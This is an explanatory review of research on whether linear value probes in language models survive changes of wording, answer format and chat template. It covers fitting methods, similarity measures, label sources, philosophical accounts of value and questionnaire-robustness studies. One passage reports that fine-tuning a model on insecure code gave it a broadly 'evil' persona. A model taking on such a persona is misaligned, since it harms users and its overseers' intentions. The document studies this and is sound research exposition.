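# Testing whether value probes in language models survive changes of wording, answer format and chat template

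## What a value probe is and what invariance means

A value probe is a small statistical model, usually a linear one, that estimates what a language model favours, or which value a text expresses. It uses the numbers the language model computes internally while processing the text. Researchers build such probes because a model's answers to questions about values often change when someone rewords the question, reorders the options or asks for a rating instead of a letter. A probe may be able to detect something steadier underneath those answers. To find out, researchers fit a probe under one set of conditions and check whether its readings hold when the wording, the answer format or the markup around the prompt changes. If they hold, the probe is invariant to that change. Few studies have tested value probes this way. Much of the evidence comes from probes for other properties, such as whether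 a statement is true, and applies to values only by analogy.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its own output to every token's vector, as described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. The vector at layer 30 is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of the first 30 layers. An activation is this vector at one layer for one token. A prompt of 100 tokens in a model with 60 layers yields 6,000 activations, and anyone building a probe must choose among them.

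Most researchers choose a token near the end of the prompt, because a token's vector can draw only on the text up to that point, and the last tokens come after the whole question. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) compared four options on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google: the token that closes the user's message, the next token, which names the assistant's role, the last token before the reply begins, and an average over the words of the task itself. The first three, all of which are chat markup, predicted the model's preferences about equally well, with correlations within 0.01 of each other, and the average did visibly worse. The choice of layer made more difference. Probes at layer 2 already reached a correlation of about 0.6, accuracy peaked between layers 26 and 35, and a probe trained on an early layer predicted poorly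 when applied to activations from a late one.

### The linear probe

A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations (the probe direction), the score grows as an activation lies further along it, and b fixes where zero falls. Behind this sits the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation in some settings and not a universal law.

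One way to find w is logistic regression, which needs examples in two classes. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, had GPT-4o write passages that express one of the ten values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory (security, tradition, achievement and so on) and matching passages that express the opposite. They fitted w and b so that p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) was close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second. The fit minimises the average of −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), where y is the true class, 1 for the first group and 0 for the second.

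Ridge regression suits a graded target. Gilg and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and from the choices they fitted a utility to each task, a number such that differences between the numbers predict which task the model picks. Ridge regression finds the w and b that minimise

Σ (uᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

where uᵢ is the utility of task i. The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises large weights, and α sets the balance. On tasks outside the fitting set, the scores correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

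The simplest method uses the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, m₁ and m₀, as w, which requires no optimisation. The threshold then needs a separate rule. For a probe of the truth of medical answers, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) places the threshold midway between the two class means after projection onto w, so b = −w·(m₁ + m₀)/2.

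The method used to fit a probe can affect its invariance. Logistic regression uses every example, so it can separate the classes better than a difference of means when the line between the means is not the best direction, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes. But it can also put weight on directions in which the fitting data hardly vary, and those tend to be useless elsewhere. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tested probes fitted on one language model and applied to another. Difference-of-means probes clearly beat logistic ones on three of five datasets, narrowly beat them on a fourth, and tied on the fifth. With balanced, centred data, the logistic direction approaches the difference of means as the penalty on large weights grows, but the penalty is usually tuned for accuracy on the original data, which leaves it too weak for transfer.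 This experiment changed the model and not the prompt, so it is only suggestive here. Still, a probe may fail in a new format because of how it was fitted, even if the model's representation is stable.

### Two meanings of "value probing"

Researchers use "value probing" for two kinds of method. In the strict sense, a value probe takes a model's activations as its input. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) use "value probe" this way in *BACH-V*, for a linear readout of activations that scores each token of a text and averages the scores. Other papers use "value probing" for methods that take the model's answers or answer probabilities as input, which are better called questionnaire readouts. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave language models questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and estimated a probability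 for each answer option from the model's probability for the option's letter, from its probability for the complete answer, or from a count over repeated replies. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses the term for posing dilemmas to a model and having a second model grade the replies.

Even in the strict sense, the term covers probes for two targets, the values a text expresses and the model's own leanings. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to texts labelled for Schwartz's ten values. It has the form s = Wh + b, with one row of weights and one score for each value. A high score for security means that the text expresses security. Gilg and colleagues looked for the model's own leanings. They distinguish descriptive representations from evaluative ones using the example of ice cream, which a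 model may represent descriptively as cold or evaluatively as good. A model could process a speech praising tradition and produce a high tradition score in the first kind of probe without favouring tradition in its own choices.

### One question, three changes

A World Values Survey question about the importance of family might become this multiple-choice prompt: "How important is family in your life? A. Very important. B. Rather important. C. Not very important. D. Not at all important." The changes of wording, answer format and chat template each alter a different part of the prompt.

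- Rewording: "How much does family matter to you?", followed by the same four options.
- Answer format: "How important is family in your life? Reply with a number from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important)." A free-text version would end with "Reply in a sentence or two."
- Chat template: the original question and options, word for word, inside the markup that a conversational model expects.

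Researchers can also keep the multiple-choice format and vary the answer encoding, which is the choice of symbol for each answer. Shen and colleagues reversed the labels, so that D stood for "very important", and in another variant replaced the letters with digits.

Models trained for conversation receive every message in a fixed wrapping, the chat template, which users never see. A model trained only on raw text receives a token that marks the beginning, then the bare text, which it continues. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Lambert (2026) describes the common templates in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In a template derived from OpenAI's ChatML, the family question would reach the model as a marker that opens a message, the word "user", a line break, the question with its options, and a marker that closes the message. Another opening marker and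 the word "assistant" follow, with nothing after them, which cues the model to reply. If there is a system message, which holds instructions that the user does not see, it goes first, in the same wrapping.

Chat templates differ in which marker tokens they include. The Zephyr template has a separate opening marker for each role and a closing marker after every message. The Tülu template, as Lambert prints it, has no closing marker after the user's message. Gilg and colleagues took their Gemma activations at the marker that closes the user's message, and that token would not exist under Tülu's template. (The Gemma and Qwen templates, which they did use, line up one for one at this point.) A change of template can therefore alter what surrounds a question and also remove or replace the token the probe is applied to, so anyone comparing results across templates has to state which positions they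 treat as equivalent. Changing the answer format causes a milder version of the same problem, since the prompt may end with a list of options in one case and a request for a number in the other.

### Four things that may stay fixed

Calling a probe "stable" can mean several things, and an invented example shows how much these meanings differ. A probe scores four items, first in a multiple-choice format and then in a rating format. A score above zero counts as the model favouring the item.

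| Item | Multiple choice | Rating | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 2.0 | 3.5 | favoured in both |
| Friends | 1.0 | 2.5 | favoured in both |
| Fame | −0.5 | 1.0 | flips to favoured |
| Luxury | −1.0 | 0.5 | flips to favoured |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1 and the items keep their order, so rank invariance holds. But every score has risen by 1.5, so level invariance fails, and two of the four classifications flip when the threshold is zero.

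This pattern would arise if the rating format added the same vector c to every activation. The new score would be w·(h + c) + b, which equals the old score plus w·c, so every item would move by the same amount, here 1.5. Subtracting each format's average (0.375 and 1.875) makes the two columns identical again. However, this correction requires data from the new format, and it would also remove a genuine change if the model had come to favour every item more.

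Liscio and colleagues standardise each value's score by its mean and spread over the training texts, then subtract one value's score from its rival's. This makes values comparable with each other but does not remove a shift c due to format. Standardising leaves the shift in because the mean comes from the training texts, and subtracting may not cancel it because each value has its own weights, so c can change the two scores by different amounts.

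*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports a case in vision models where a probe's predictions stayed correlated with the true values but were far off in level. Probes fitted on images in one drawing style and applied to another gave predictions that correlated with the true properties of the scenes at 0.38 in one direction and 0.53 in the other. The uncorrected R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average, was −58.8. Centring did not help because the features had a different scale in the two styles. Rescaling the probe's output on half of the new images raised R² to 0.16 and 0.31.

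Most studies report accuracy on transfer. In a transfer test, researchers fit the probe under one condition and score it under another without refitting. They often use AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if family and friends are the true positives in the table, it is 1 in both formats, even though accuracy at the zero threshold drops from 100 to 50 per cent. A study that reports AUROC alone therefore cannot detect a shift in level. A steady AUROC also does not guarantee rank invariance, because family and friends could swap places without changing it. Liscio and colleagues sensibly report both AUROC (0.82 to 0.84 across three models) and Spearman correlation, which compares whole orderings (0.65 to 0.66). These figures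 measure how well the probes match the value labels when the format does not change.

Invariance of the probe direction is a separate property. To test it, one fits a second probe from scratch in the new format and checks whether its w points the same way as the first probe's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It can be badly misleading, because two probes can have a low cosine similarity and still rank every item identically. For example, if activations have two entries and only the first varies, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 10) have a cosine of about 0.1 but produce the same ranking, because the second entry adds the same constant to every item's score.

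Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, propose a measure that avoids this. For directions u and v and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations in the new data, it is

u·Σv / (√(u·Σu) √(v·Σv))

which is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. In the toy case it equals 1. They tested it with probes for truthfulness, for gender and for general language tasks, none of them about values, and asked how well a straight line through each similarity measure predicted AUROC on transfer. The weighted measure achieved an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition. Ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06. (The fit is looser, at 0.79, when the reference probe is a difference of means.) A low cosine between a probe fitted on multiple choice and one fitted on ratings is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the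 value differently in the two formats.

Good accuracy does not identify a unique direction either. Gilg and colleagues removed their probe direction from the activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated the procedure. Accuracy barely changed on tasks like those in the fitting set, but it collapsed on unseen topics after the first removal. Several directions therefore worked on familiar tasks, but only the first generalised.

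### Why invariance alone proves little

Invariance is also easy to achieve with a measure that carries no information. Shen and colleagues note that a scoring scheme that gave every option equal probability, regardless of the question or how it is asked, would be the most robust measure of a model's values available, but it would be meaningless. Their argument concerns questionnaire readouts, but it also applies to probes. A probe with w set to zero gives every item the score b in every format. Its level, order and direction never change, and its AUROC stays at 0.5, which is chance level.

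A realistic danger is that a probe responds to something stable but irrelevant to the value it is meant to detect. When Jin and colleagues first had GPT-4o write examples for "security" without further controls, the positive passages often used words like "online", "digital" and "financial", which the negative ones hardly contained. Of the 25 most frequent context words in each set, 22 were missing from the other set's top 25. Matching the contexts of the positive and negative passages reduced that number to 8. A probe fitted to the unmatched data partly detects talk of computers and money. It might survive every rewording that keeps the topic, but that stability would not show that it detects security as a value.

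A good probe's readings should therefore stay the same under changes that are irrelevant to the value and move when something relevant changes. Zhang and colleagues require, for example, that a probe for a given value score higher on texts about that value than on texts about other values. Shen and colleagues test whether adding a respondent's country moves their readouts towards the answers of people who live there, and whether the readouts agree with how the model rates concrete actions. For a probe of preferences, the natural test is to change what the model prefers and see whether the score changes accordingly. These tests don't establish whether the model uses the information the probe picks up. Barez and colleagues stress that high accuracy shows only that the information can be recovered from the activations.

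Testers have to decide beforehand which changes count as irrelevant, and this is not always easy. Swapping the letters A and D seems safe. But "How much does family matter to you?" is a slightly different question from "How important is family in your life?", and a forced choice among four options leaves out distinctions that a free reply could express. People also answer surveys differently when the framing or order of the questions changes. If a probe score moves a little between a free-text question and a multiple-choice one, the change may be an error, or it may correctly reflect a difference between the questions.

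## Why there is no independent record of a model's values

Researchers can test a truth probe by counting how often it correctly classifies statements known to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France". This compares the probe with the facts rather than with the model's beliefs, but on easy questions the two should mostly agree. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that tracking the truth helps a system predict text. If a capable model has beliefs at all, most of its beliefs about well-settled matters should therefore be true.

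Knowing the correct answers also helps researchers detect bad probes. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that classified common facts with over 80 per cent accuracy. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even for probes trained on other negated sentences. The probes had learned some property that coincided with truth in the original statements but not in the new ones. Discovering this required knowing which statements were true.

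No fact outside a model settles whether it favours security over adventure. The developer's stated aims, the model's answers and the model's choices could each serve as the standard, but any of them could differ from what the model favours, and no further record would show which is right. Psychologists have the same difficulty with traits such as extraversion. They call it a question of construct validity, meaning whether a measure captures what it is named after, and they usually approach it by checking whether several imperfect measures agree where they should.

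### Four sources of labels

A probe learns from labels, so the meaning of its score depends on where the labels came from. Value probes have four main sources.

| Source of the labels | What a high score can indicate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Texts tagged for value content | The text is about the value | Whether the model favours the value |
| The model's own choices | The model tends to pick options like this one | Whether the same ranking governs its other behaviour |
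| Replies under an instruction to hold a value | The model is expressing the value as instructed | What the model favours without the instruction |
| Training meant to instil a value | The model resembles one that had this training | Whether the training instilled that value or something else |

The written aims of deliberate training look most like a record of a model's values, but they record what developers intended, which training can fail to achieve. Anthropic, for example, guides the training of its Claude models with a constitution that describes a character and a set of values. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews cases in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gave it a broadly "evil" persona that also appeared in unrelated contexts. Someone who labelled that model "insecure code", based on its training examples, would have missed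 most of what changed.

### Being about a value and favouring it

Probes fitted to tagged texts have a more basic problem, because the values a text expresses need not be the model's own. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) fitted probes for the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgement to concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Each category had 40 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair was tagged with the category, and the other was a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. The probes used the model's activations, averaged over each sentence, to tell the two apart.

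The label records only that a sentence concerns care or harm. It doesn't even record whether the sentence expresses approval of what it describes. "The neighbours were right to take the old man in" and "The neighbours were fools to take the old man in" are both about care, so a probe that gave both a high score would be working as intended.

The six directions were clearly distinct, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.26, so the probes picked up more than a general sense that a text is moral. The moral directions still have something in common, since directions built in the same way for non-moral concepts had a mean similarity of only 0.013. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the common element could be emotional charge rather than morality. But even detailed moral representations don't show which values the model endorses. In one dilemma, which sets care against authority, a nurse breaks protocol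 to spare a dying patient hours of pain. Probes told such dilemmas from neutral sentences with a mean accuracy of 94.2 per cent. The accuracy would be the same whether the model favoured the nurse or the protocol, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension between the values and not a resolved judgement.

The choice of contrast also changes what a direction means. Contrasting sentences about care with neutral ones captures everything that distinguishes talk about care from ordinary talk, including whatever it shares with talk about fairness or loyalty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead contrasts each foundation with the other foundations, or with breaches of social convention, in 14 models. It then applies the directions to Reddit posts that people had labelled for moral content. The models' representations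 separated the foundations in line with the human labels. This is good evidence that the directions capture moral content as people read it, but not that they capture the models' own values.

Yu and colleagues also steered the models by adding the directions to the activations, which shifted the models' moral judgements in predictable ways. They count this as evidence against "moral mimicry", the idea that models merely reproduce the surface patterns of moral language. Steering shows that a direction can affect judgements, but not how much weight the model gives to a foundation when nobody intervenes, which one would want to know before saying that the model holds the value.

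### Intrinsic and prompted values

Labels taken from a model's own replies seem to come closer to the model's leanings. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether replies from ordinary conversation yield the same direction as replies from a model instructed to hold a value. They took 26,334 opening questions from real chatbot conversations and collected two sets of replies, one with no system prompt and one with a system prompt that told the model to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini sorted each set into replies that expressed the value and replies that did not. For each value, the difference between the two groups' mean activations gave an "intrinsic" vector from the first set and a "prompted" vector from the second.

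The vectors for the same value overlapped, with positive cosine similarities, but they were far from identical. To see what each contained on its own, Han and colleagues subtracted from each vector v its projection onto the other vector u:

v′ = v − (v·u / u·u) u

They then steered with the full vectors and with the remainders, and measured how far the model's answers moved towards the target value on the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a standard survey that describes people and asks how similar the respondent is. The model answered either on a six-point scale or in free text, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10. These are the average shifts for Qwen2.5-7B across ten values and five languages:

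| Vector added | Six-point scale | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the six-point scale, the prompted vector kept 73 per cent of its effect after the overlap was subtracted, and the intrinsic vector kept 27 per cent. Loss of length does not easily explain the gap, because the subtraction shortens both vectors by the same proportion at any given layer. Han and colleagues infer that prompted vectors contain extra information. In free text, however, both vectors kept about half of their effect. The prompted vector's apparent advantage therefore depends on the answer format, so a single questionnaire may not be enough to establish what a value direction contains.

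Some of the extra information has little to do with any particular value. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each of ten values. The differences pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.476, and their average accounted for 48 to 68 per cent of the variance among them. Steering along this average made models comply better with instructions about grammatical gender in translation, so it appears to be a general component for following instructions. A probe fitted to prompted replies may pick up this component along with the value. Its score could then change when a prompt adds an instruction such as "reply with a number only", although nobody seems to have tested this.

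The overlapping part is a better candidate for the value itself. Schwartz's theory arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. The shared directions roughly reproduced this arrangement, while the differences between intrinsic and prompted vectors did not. But a model that had only learned how people write about values would probably reproduce the circle too, because people's values have that structure.

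The method also doesn't show that the values it finds are "intrinsic". The same model, with the same training, wrote both the replies that expressed security and the replies that did not. The vector therefore distinguishes when the model expresses security from when it doesn't, and many of these differences must come from the questions. For example, almost any model will give a reply about security to a user who asks about door locks.

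### Behaviour as a substitute standard

If labels are unreliable, testers might judge a probe by whether it predicts behaviour. Choices between options are the obvious behaviour to test first, because they can reveal a consistent ranking. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a given number of people from one country or another, and fitted utilities to each model's choices. The utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest accuracy for any model and type of outcome was 0.889.

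They next tested whether the models would do better work for outcomes the models had chosen. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations as competition entries. In the prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promise. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

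Promising a preferred outcome did not improve the models' entries over the baseline. The models could have done better, and the judges could see differences in quality, because entries written when the prompt urged the model to try hard beat the same baseline 76.8 per cent of the time. Entries written under a promise to fund something harmful won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor, which suggests that the models did not simply treat the sponsor as fiction. But Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, so the drop in quality may come from that training and not from any weighing of outcomes.

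The study covers only one kind of behaviour, the quality of written work, so it does not show that models have no preferences. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Preferences fitted to choices may therefore predict decisions that resemble choices but not effort. A probe that predicts utilities well, like that of Gilg and colleagues, has been shown to predict choices, but its relation to other behaviour needs separate evidence.

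Asking models to describe themselves works even less well. Earlier studies had found a gap between self-description and behaviour, but they used personality tests made for people, so the tests could have been at fault. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) uses 300 new questionnaire items about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gives each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers were very consistent and fell into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. These are traits of style and conduct, not values in Schwartz's sense, but researchers use the same method for values.

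The models' self-descriptions hardly matched their behavior. Human raters scored samples of the models' open-ended replies for the same five traits, and the mean correlation with self-description was 0.09 (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noisy ratings cannot fully account for this, because the raters' scores correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of judge models. The raters agreed most about guardedness, yet its correlation with self-description was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick's self-description was slightly less guarded than average, but the raters scored its replies as far more guarded than average. Only verbosity had a sizeable correlation, 0.40, which is uncertain because the sample was only 25 models.

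The question format also affected the results. Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with short scenarios, and the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated (the mean correlation was −0.07). A probe that agreed with one questionnaire would therefore disagree with the other, so agreement with a questionnaire is not enough to validate a probe.

Judge models are not a neutral standard either. For responsiveness, self-description correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference is barely significant in a single uncorrected test, so it is only suggestive. It is still a reason to check judge models against people whenever those models supply the labels for a value probe, as Han and colleagues did with their classifier.

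### Three accounts of a real value

A model might consistently choose an outcome but put no extra effort into bringing it about. Whether it values that outcome depends on what a value is, which philosophers disagree about. Their accounts also lead to different conclusions when a probe's reading changes with the format.

#### A value as an internal state

Representationalists hold that to desire something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right part in producing behaviour. This account suits probing best because it implies that there is something inside the model to find. Representationalists disagree about how much the representation must do to count as a desire. Patrick Butlin's chapter *Desire in AI* weighs the arguments for and against attributing desires to AI. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, one consideration is that many AI systems learn by reinforcement,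 and similar forms of learning are associated with desires in humans and animals.

In a paper on language agents (language models with added memory and stored goals), Butlin argues that a system can represent a goal without desiring it. The university teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* set out his argument, which uses Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is in a state that makes him turn on radios although he sees nothing good in their being on. Butlin adds two conditions for genuine desire. The system must use the state in practical reasoning, where actions can succeed or fail as means to an end, and it must have acquired the state through processes that tend to make its desires fit together. Agents whose designers fix their goals fail the second condition. A value newly written into a system prompt would presumably fail it too, which is a reason not to treat prompted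 replies as labels for what a model values.

Suppose a probe's score for security drops when the answer format changes from multiple choice to rating, but the model's choices stay the same. The state that drives the choices has probably not changed, and the probe is also picking up something about the format. If the choices change too, the format may have altered either the state itself or how the model uses it. Steering the model along the probe's direction can help distinguish these cases, because a direction that encodes the value should shift choices in both formats.

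#### A value as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists define a system's desires and values by what it would do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) describes valuing as a habitual pattern of acting in and reacting to the world, which no particular internal state has to produce. Interpretationists hold the related view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour.

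On these accounts a probe is at most an indicator, and it is right only if it matches the pattern of behaviour. If the score changes across formats while the choices stay the same, the probe is wrong. If the choices change and the score does not, the probe is missing something, because reacting differently to different formats is part of the model's dispositions. In that case the model values security less firmly than the multiple-choice answers suggested, or values it only in some settings. The results of Zhou and Ackerman fit these accounts without paradox. Their models were disposed to choose certain outcomes but not to work for them, so they had part of the pattern that we call valuing in people.

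#### A value as belonging to a persona

Both accounts assume that the probe measures the value of one subject, an assumption that Beckmann and Butlin question. They ask which entity would have a language model's mental states, if there are any, and they regard the model as a whole as a poor candidate, partly because its behaviour differs so much between contexts. They argue instead for the "virtual instance", the model as it runs in a single conversation, and introduce two alternatives that involve personas, which *This Is So Claude!* (2026) summarises. The instance-persona view picks out the part of a conversation during which the model stays within one persona, and the model-persona view groups such parts across conversations.

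This matters for invariance tests because researchers normally run each format in a separate conversation. If every conversation has its own subject, a stable score shows that two subjects agree, not that one subject kept its value. On the model-persona view, the test can follow a single subject if both formats evoke the same persona. Swapping the letters A and D should hardly affect the persona, so the probe's reading should stay the same. Removing the chat template might well affect it, since the assistant persona comes from training on conversations, and then the two readings could differ and both be correct.

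A tester could excuse any failed probe by saying that the model's persona changed, so that claim needs evidence besides the change in the value score. Researchers have found directions in activation space, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. If the persona changed with the format, readings along several of these vectors should change too. Beckmann and Butlin treat the evidence on personas as preliminary, so this check would also be tentative.

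### Which standards for belief carry over to values

Herrmann and Levinstein do not expect behaviour alone to reveal what a model believes. With people, one can offer a bet that pays a dollar if a claim is true and see whether they take it, but a language model cannot receive the dollar and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards, all matters of degree, for counting an internal representation as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

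Accuracy carries over least well from beliefs to values, because there is no correct answer to how much a model values family. The closest equivalent is to start with preferences that nearly everyone would expect the model to have. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest something similar for belief, comparing the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language by starting with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. For a model trained as an assistant, an obvious preference might be answering a harmless question over insulting the person who asked it. A probe that gets this wrong is probably broken. But such cases provide little evidence about contested values, which are the ones people want to measure.

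The coherence requirement for beliefs applies only partly to preferences. It says that rewording a statement without changing its meaning should not change the belief a probe extracts, which is what tests of rewording check. Coherent beliefs should also roughly obey the laws of probability. For preferences, a natural counterpart is transitivity (a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C), and the choices in Zhou and Ackerman's study passed checks for it. The rule for combined statements is harder to apply to preferences, because how much someone wants two umbrellas does not follow from how much they want each one, whereas the truth of "A and B" does follow from the truth of A and of B.

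Coherence is also too easy to satisfy. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "believed by most Westerners" is about as coherent a property as truth. Likewise, a probe that detected what most people value could be fully coherent even if the model's own values were different.

Uniformity requires the same way of reading a representation to work across subjects, and it matters even more for a value probe that should also work across formats. The evidence on truth is somewhat unfavourable. Marks and Tegmark, whose work Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between affirmative and negated sentences. However, Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, which makes a representation useful to researchers. A model could represent a value differently for ratings and for free text, so a probe's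 failure to transfer between them would not prove that the model lacks the value.

The standard of use matters most for values, because a representation that doesn't influence what the model does is hardly a value on any of the three accounts. For truth, researchers can push activations from "true" towards "false" and see whether the model's answers get worse. Answers that express values can't be scored this way, so the tester has to predict which answers should change and which should not. The steering experiments by Han and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues meet the standard of use for questionnaires and moral judgements. Given Zhou and Ackerman's result, a stricter test would also examine the model's advice and effort.

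The prediction must also account for the model's beliefs, because an agent's actions depend on both its values and its beliefs. Adding a security direction should increase the chance that a model recommends a new lock more when the prompt mentions burglaries nearby than when it describes a village where nobody has ever stolen anything. If the recommendation became equally common in both cases, it would be more likely that the direction just makes the model talk about locks.

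## Questionnaire studies that vary wording and answer format

Questionnaire studies show how unstable a language model's answers are, a problem researchers hope value probes will avoid. An early demonstration, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), put questions from a US census survey to models of many sizes. Every model favoured whichever answer was labelled A, and models with a few billion parameters or fewer did so most strongly. On the question about the respondent's sex, the order of the two options determined whether GPT-2's answers over-represented or under-represented women.

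### Three readouts of one questionnaire

Shen and colleagues tested how far such effects extend to questions about values. They selected 206 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, put them to open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and took three questionnaire readouts from each model.

The token readout uses only the first token of the reply. If lᵢ is the model's raw score for the letter of option i, then

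pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

The sum includes only the valid letters, so a model that was about to write "As an AI, I have no opinions" would still get a full set of answer probabilities, calculated from the small probability it gave to those letters.

The sequence readout uses the complete answer, such as "A. Very important". It relies on perplexity (ppl), which is low when a model finds a text likely. Its inverse, 1/ppl, is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the text's tokens, and the readout is

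pᵢ = (1/pplᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/pplⱼ)

For answers of a single token, this equals the token readout.

The text readout samples N replies and counts how many choose option i:

pᵢ = nᵢ / N

Shen and colleagues sampled ten replies per prompt and split any reply without a valid answer equally among the options. Ten replies give only a coarse estimate, since an option with a true probability of 10 per cent has a 35 per cent chance of never appearing.

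They then varied the prompt in ways that should not matter. One prompt style gave a plain instruction, another began the reply for the model ("Certainly! I would select option"), and a third included a worked example about which animal lives in the water. They also varied the answer encoding, using reversed letters or digits, and averaged over the prompt styles to isolate the effect of the encoding. They kept the wording of the survey questions fixed, so the study tests changes to the surrounding prompt but not paraphrases of the questions.

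### How far the answers moved

The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the most probable option differs between two versions of the prompt. It ignores every change that leaves the top option in place. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the full distributions P and Q by measuring how far each lies from their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

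It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. The Jensen-Shannon distance is usually the square root of this number. The first question in the table uses an example from Shen and colleagues, and the second is invented.

| Question | First prompt | Second prompt | Top option | Divergence | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.40, 0.60 | same | 0.091 | 0.30 |
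| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 | changes | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The mismatch rate for these two questions is 0.5, and the only mismatch is on question 2, where the probabilities hardly moved. Most of the text-completion models that Shen and colleagues tested showed the same pattern. Their options were nearly tied, so they had more mismatches than their instruction-tuned versions but smaller distances.

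All three readouts varied considerably, but according to the published version of the study, the sequence readout was the steadiest overall. When the prompt style changed, this readout had the lowest distance in every model, but a lower mismatch rate only in Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. In earlier work on factual tests, sampled text was more robust than token probabilities. In this study, neither was consistently better across prompt styles, although text was more robust to relabelling in the Llama and Qwen models. Larger models were steadier with every readout. Models that were sensitive to prompt style also tended to be sensitive to labels, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.93 between the two mismatch rates.

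Part of the sequence readout's advantage may be arithmetical. Once a model has written "A", the rest of the answer is almost certain, because the prompt contains it. For a four-token answer, 1/ppl is then roughly the fourth root of the letter's probability. If two letters have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the token readout gives 0.86 and 0.14, while the sequence readout gives about 0.61 and 0.39. Compressing the probabilities this way limits how much they can vary, so the distance falls even if the same option stays on top. This would fit the results, in which the sequence readout had a lower distance in every model but a lower mismatch rate only in some. Shen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

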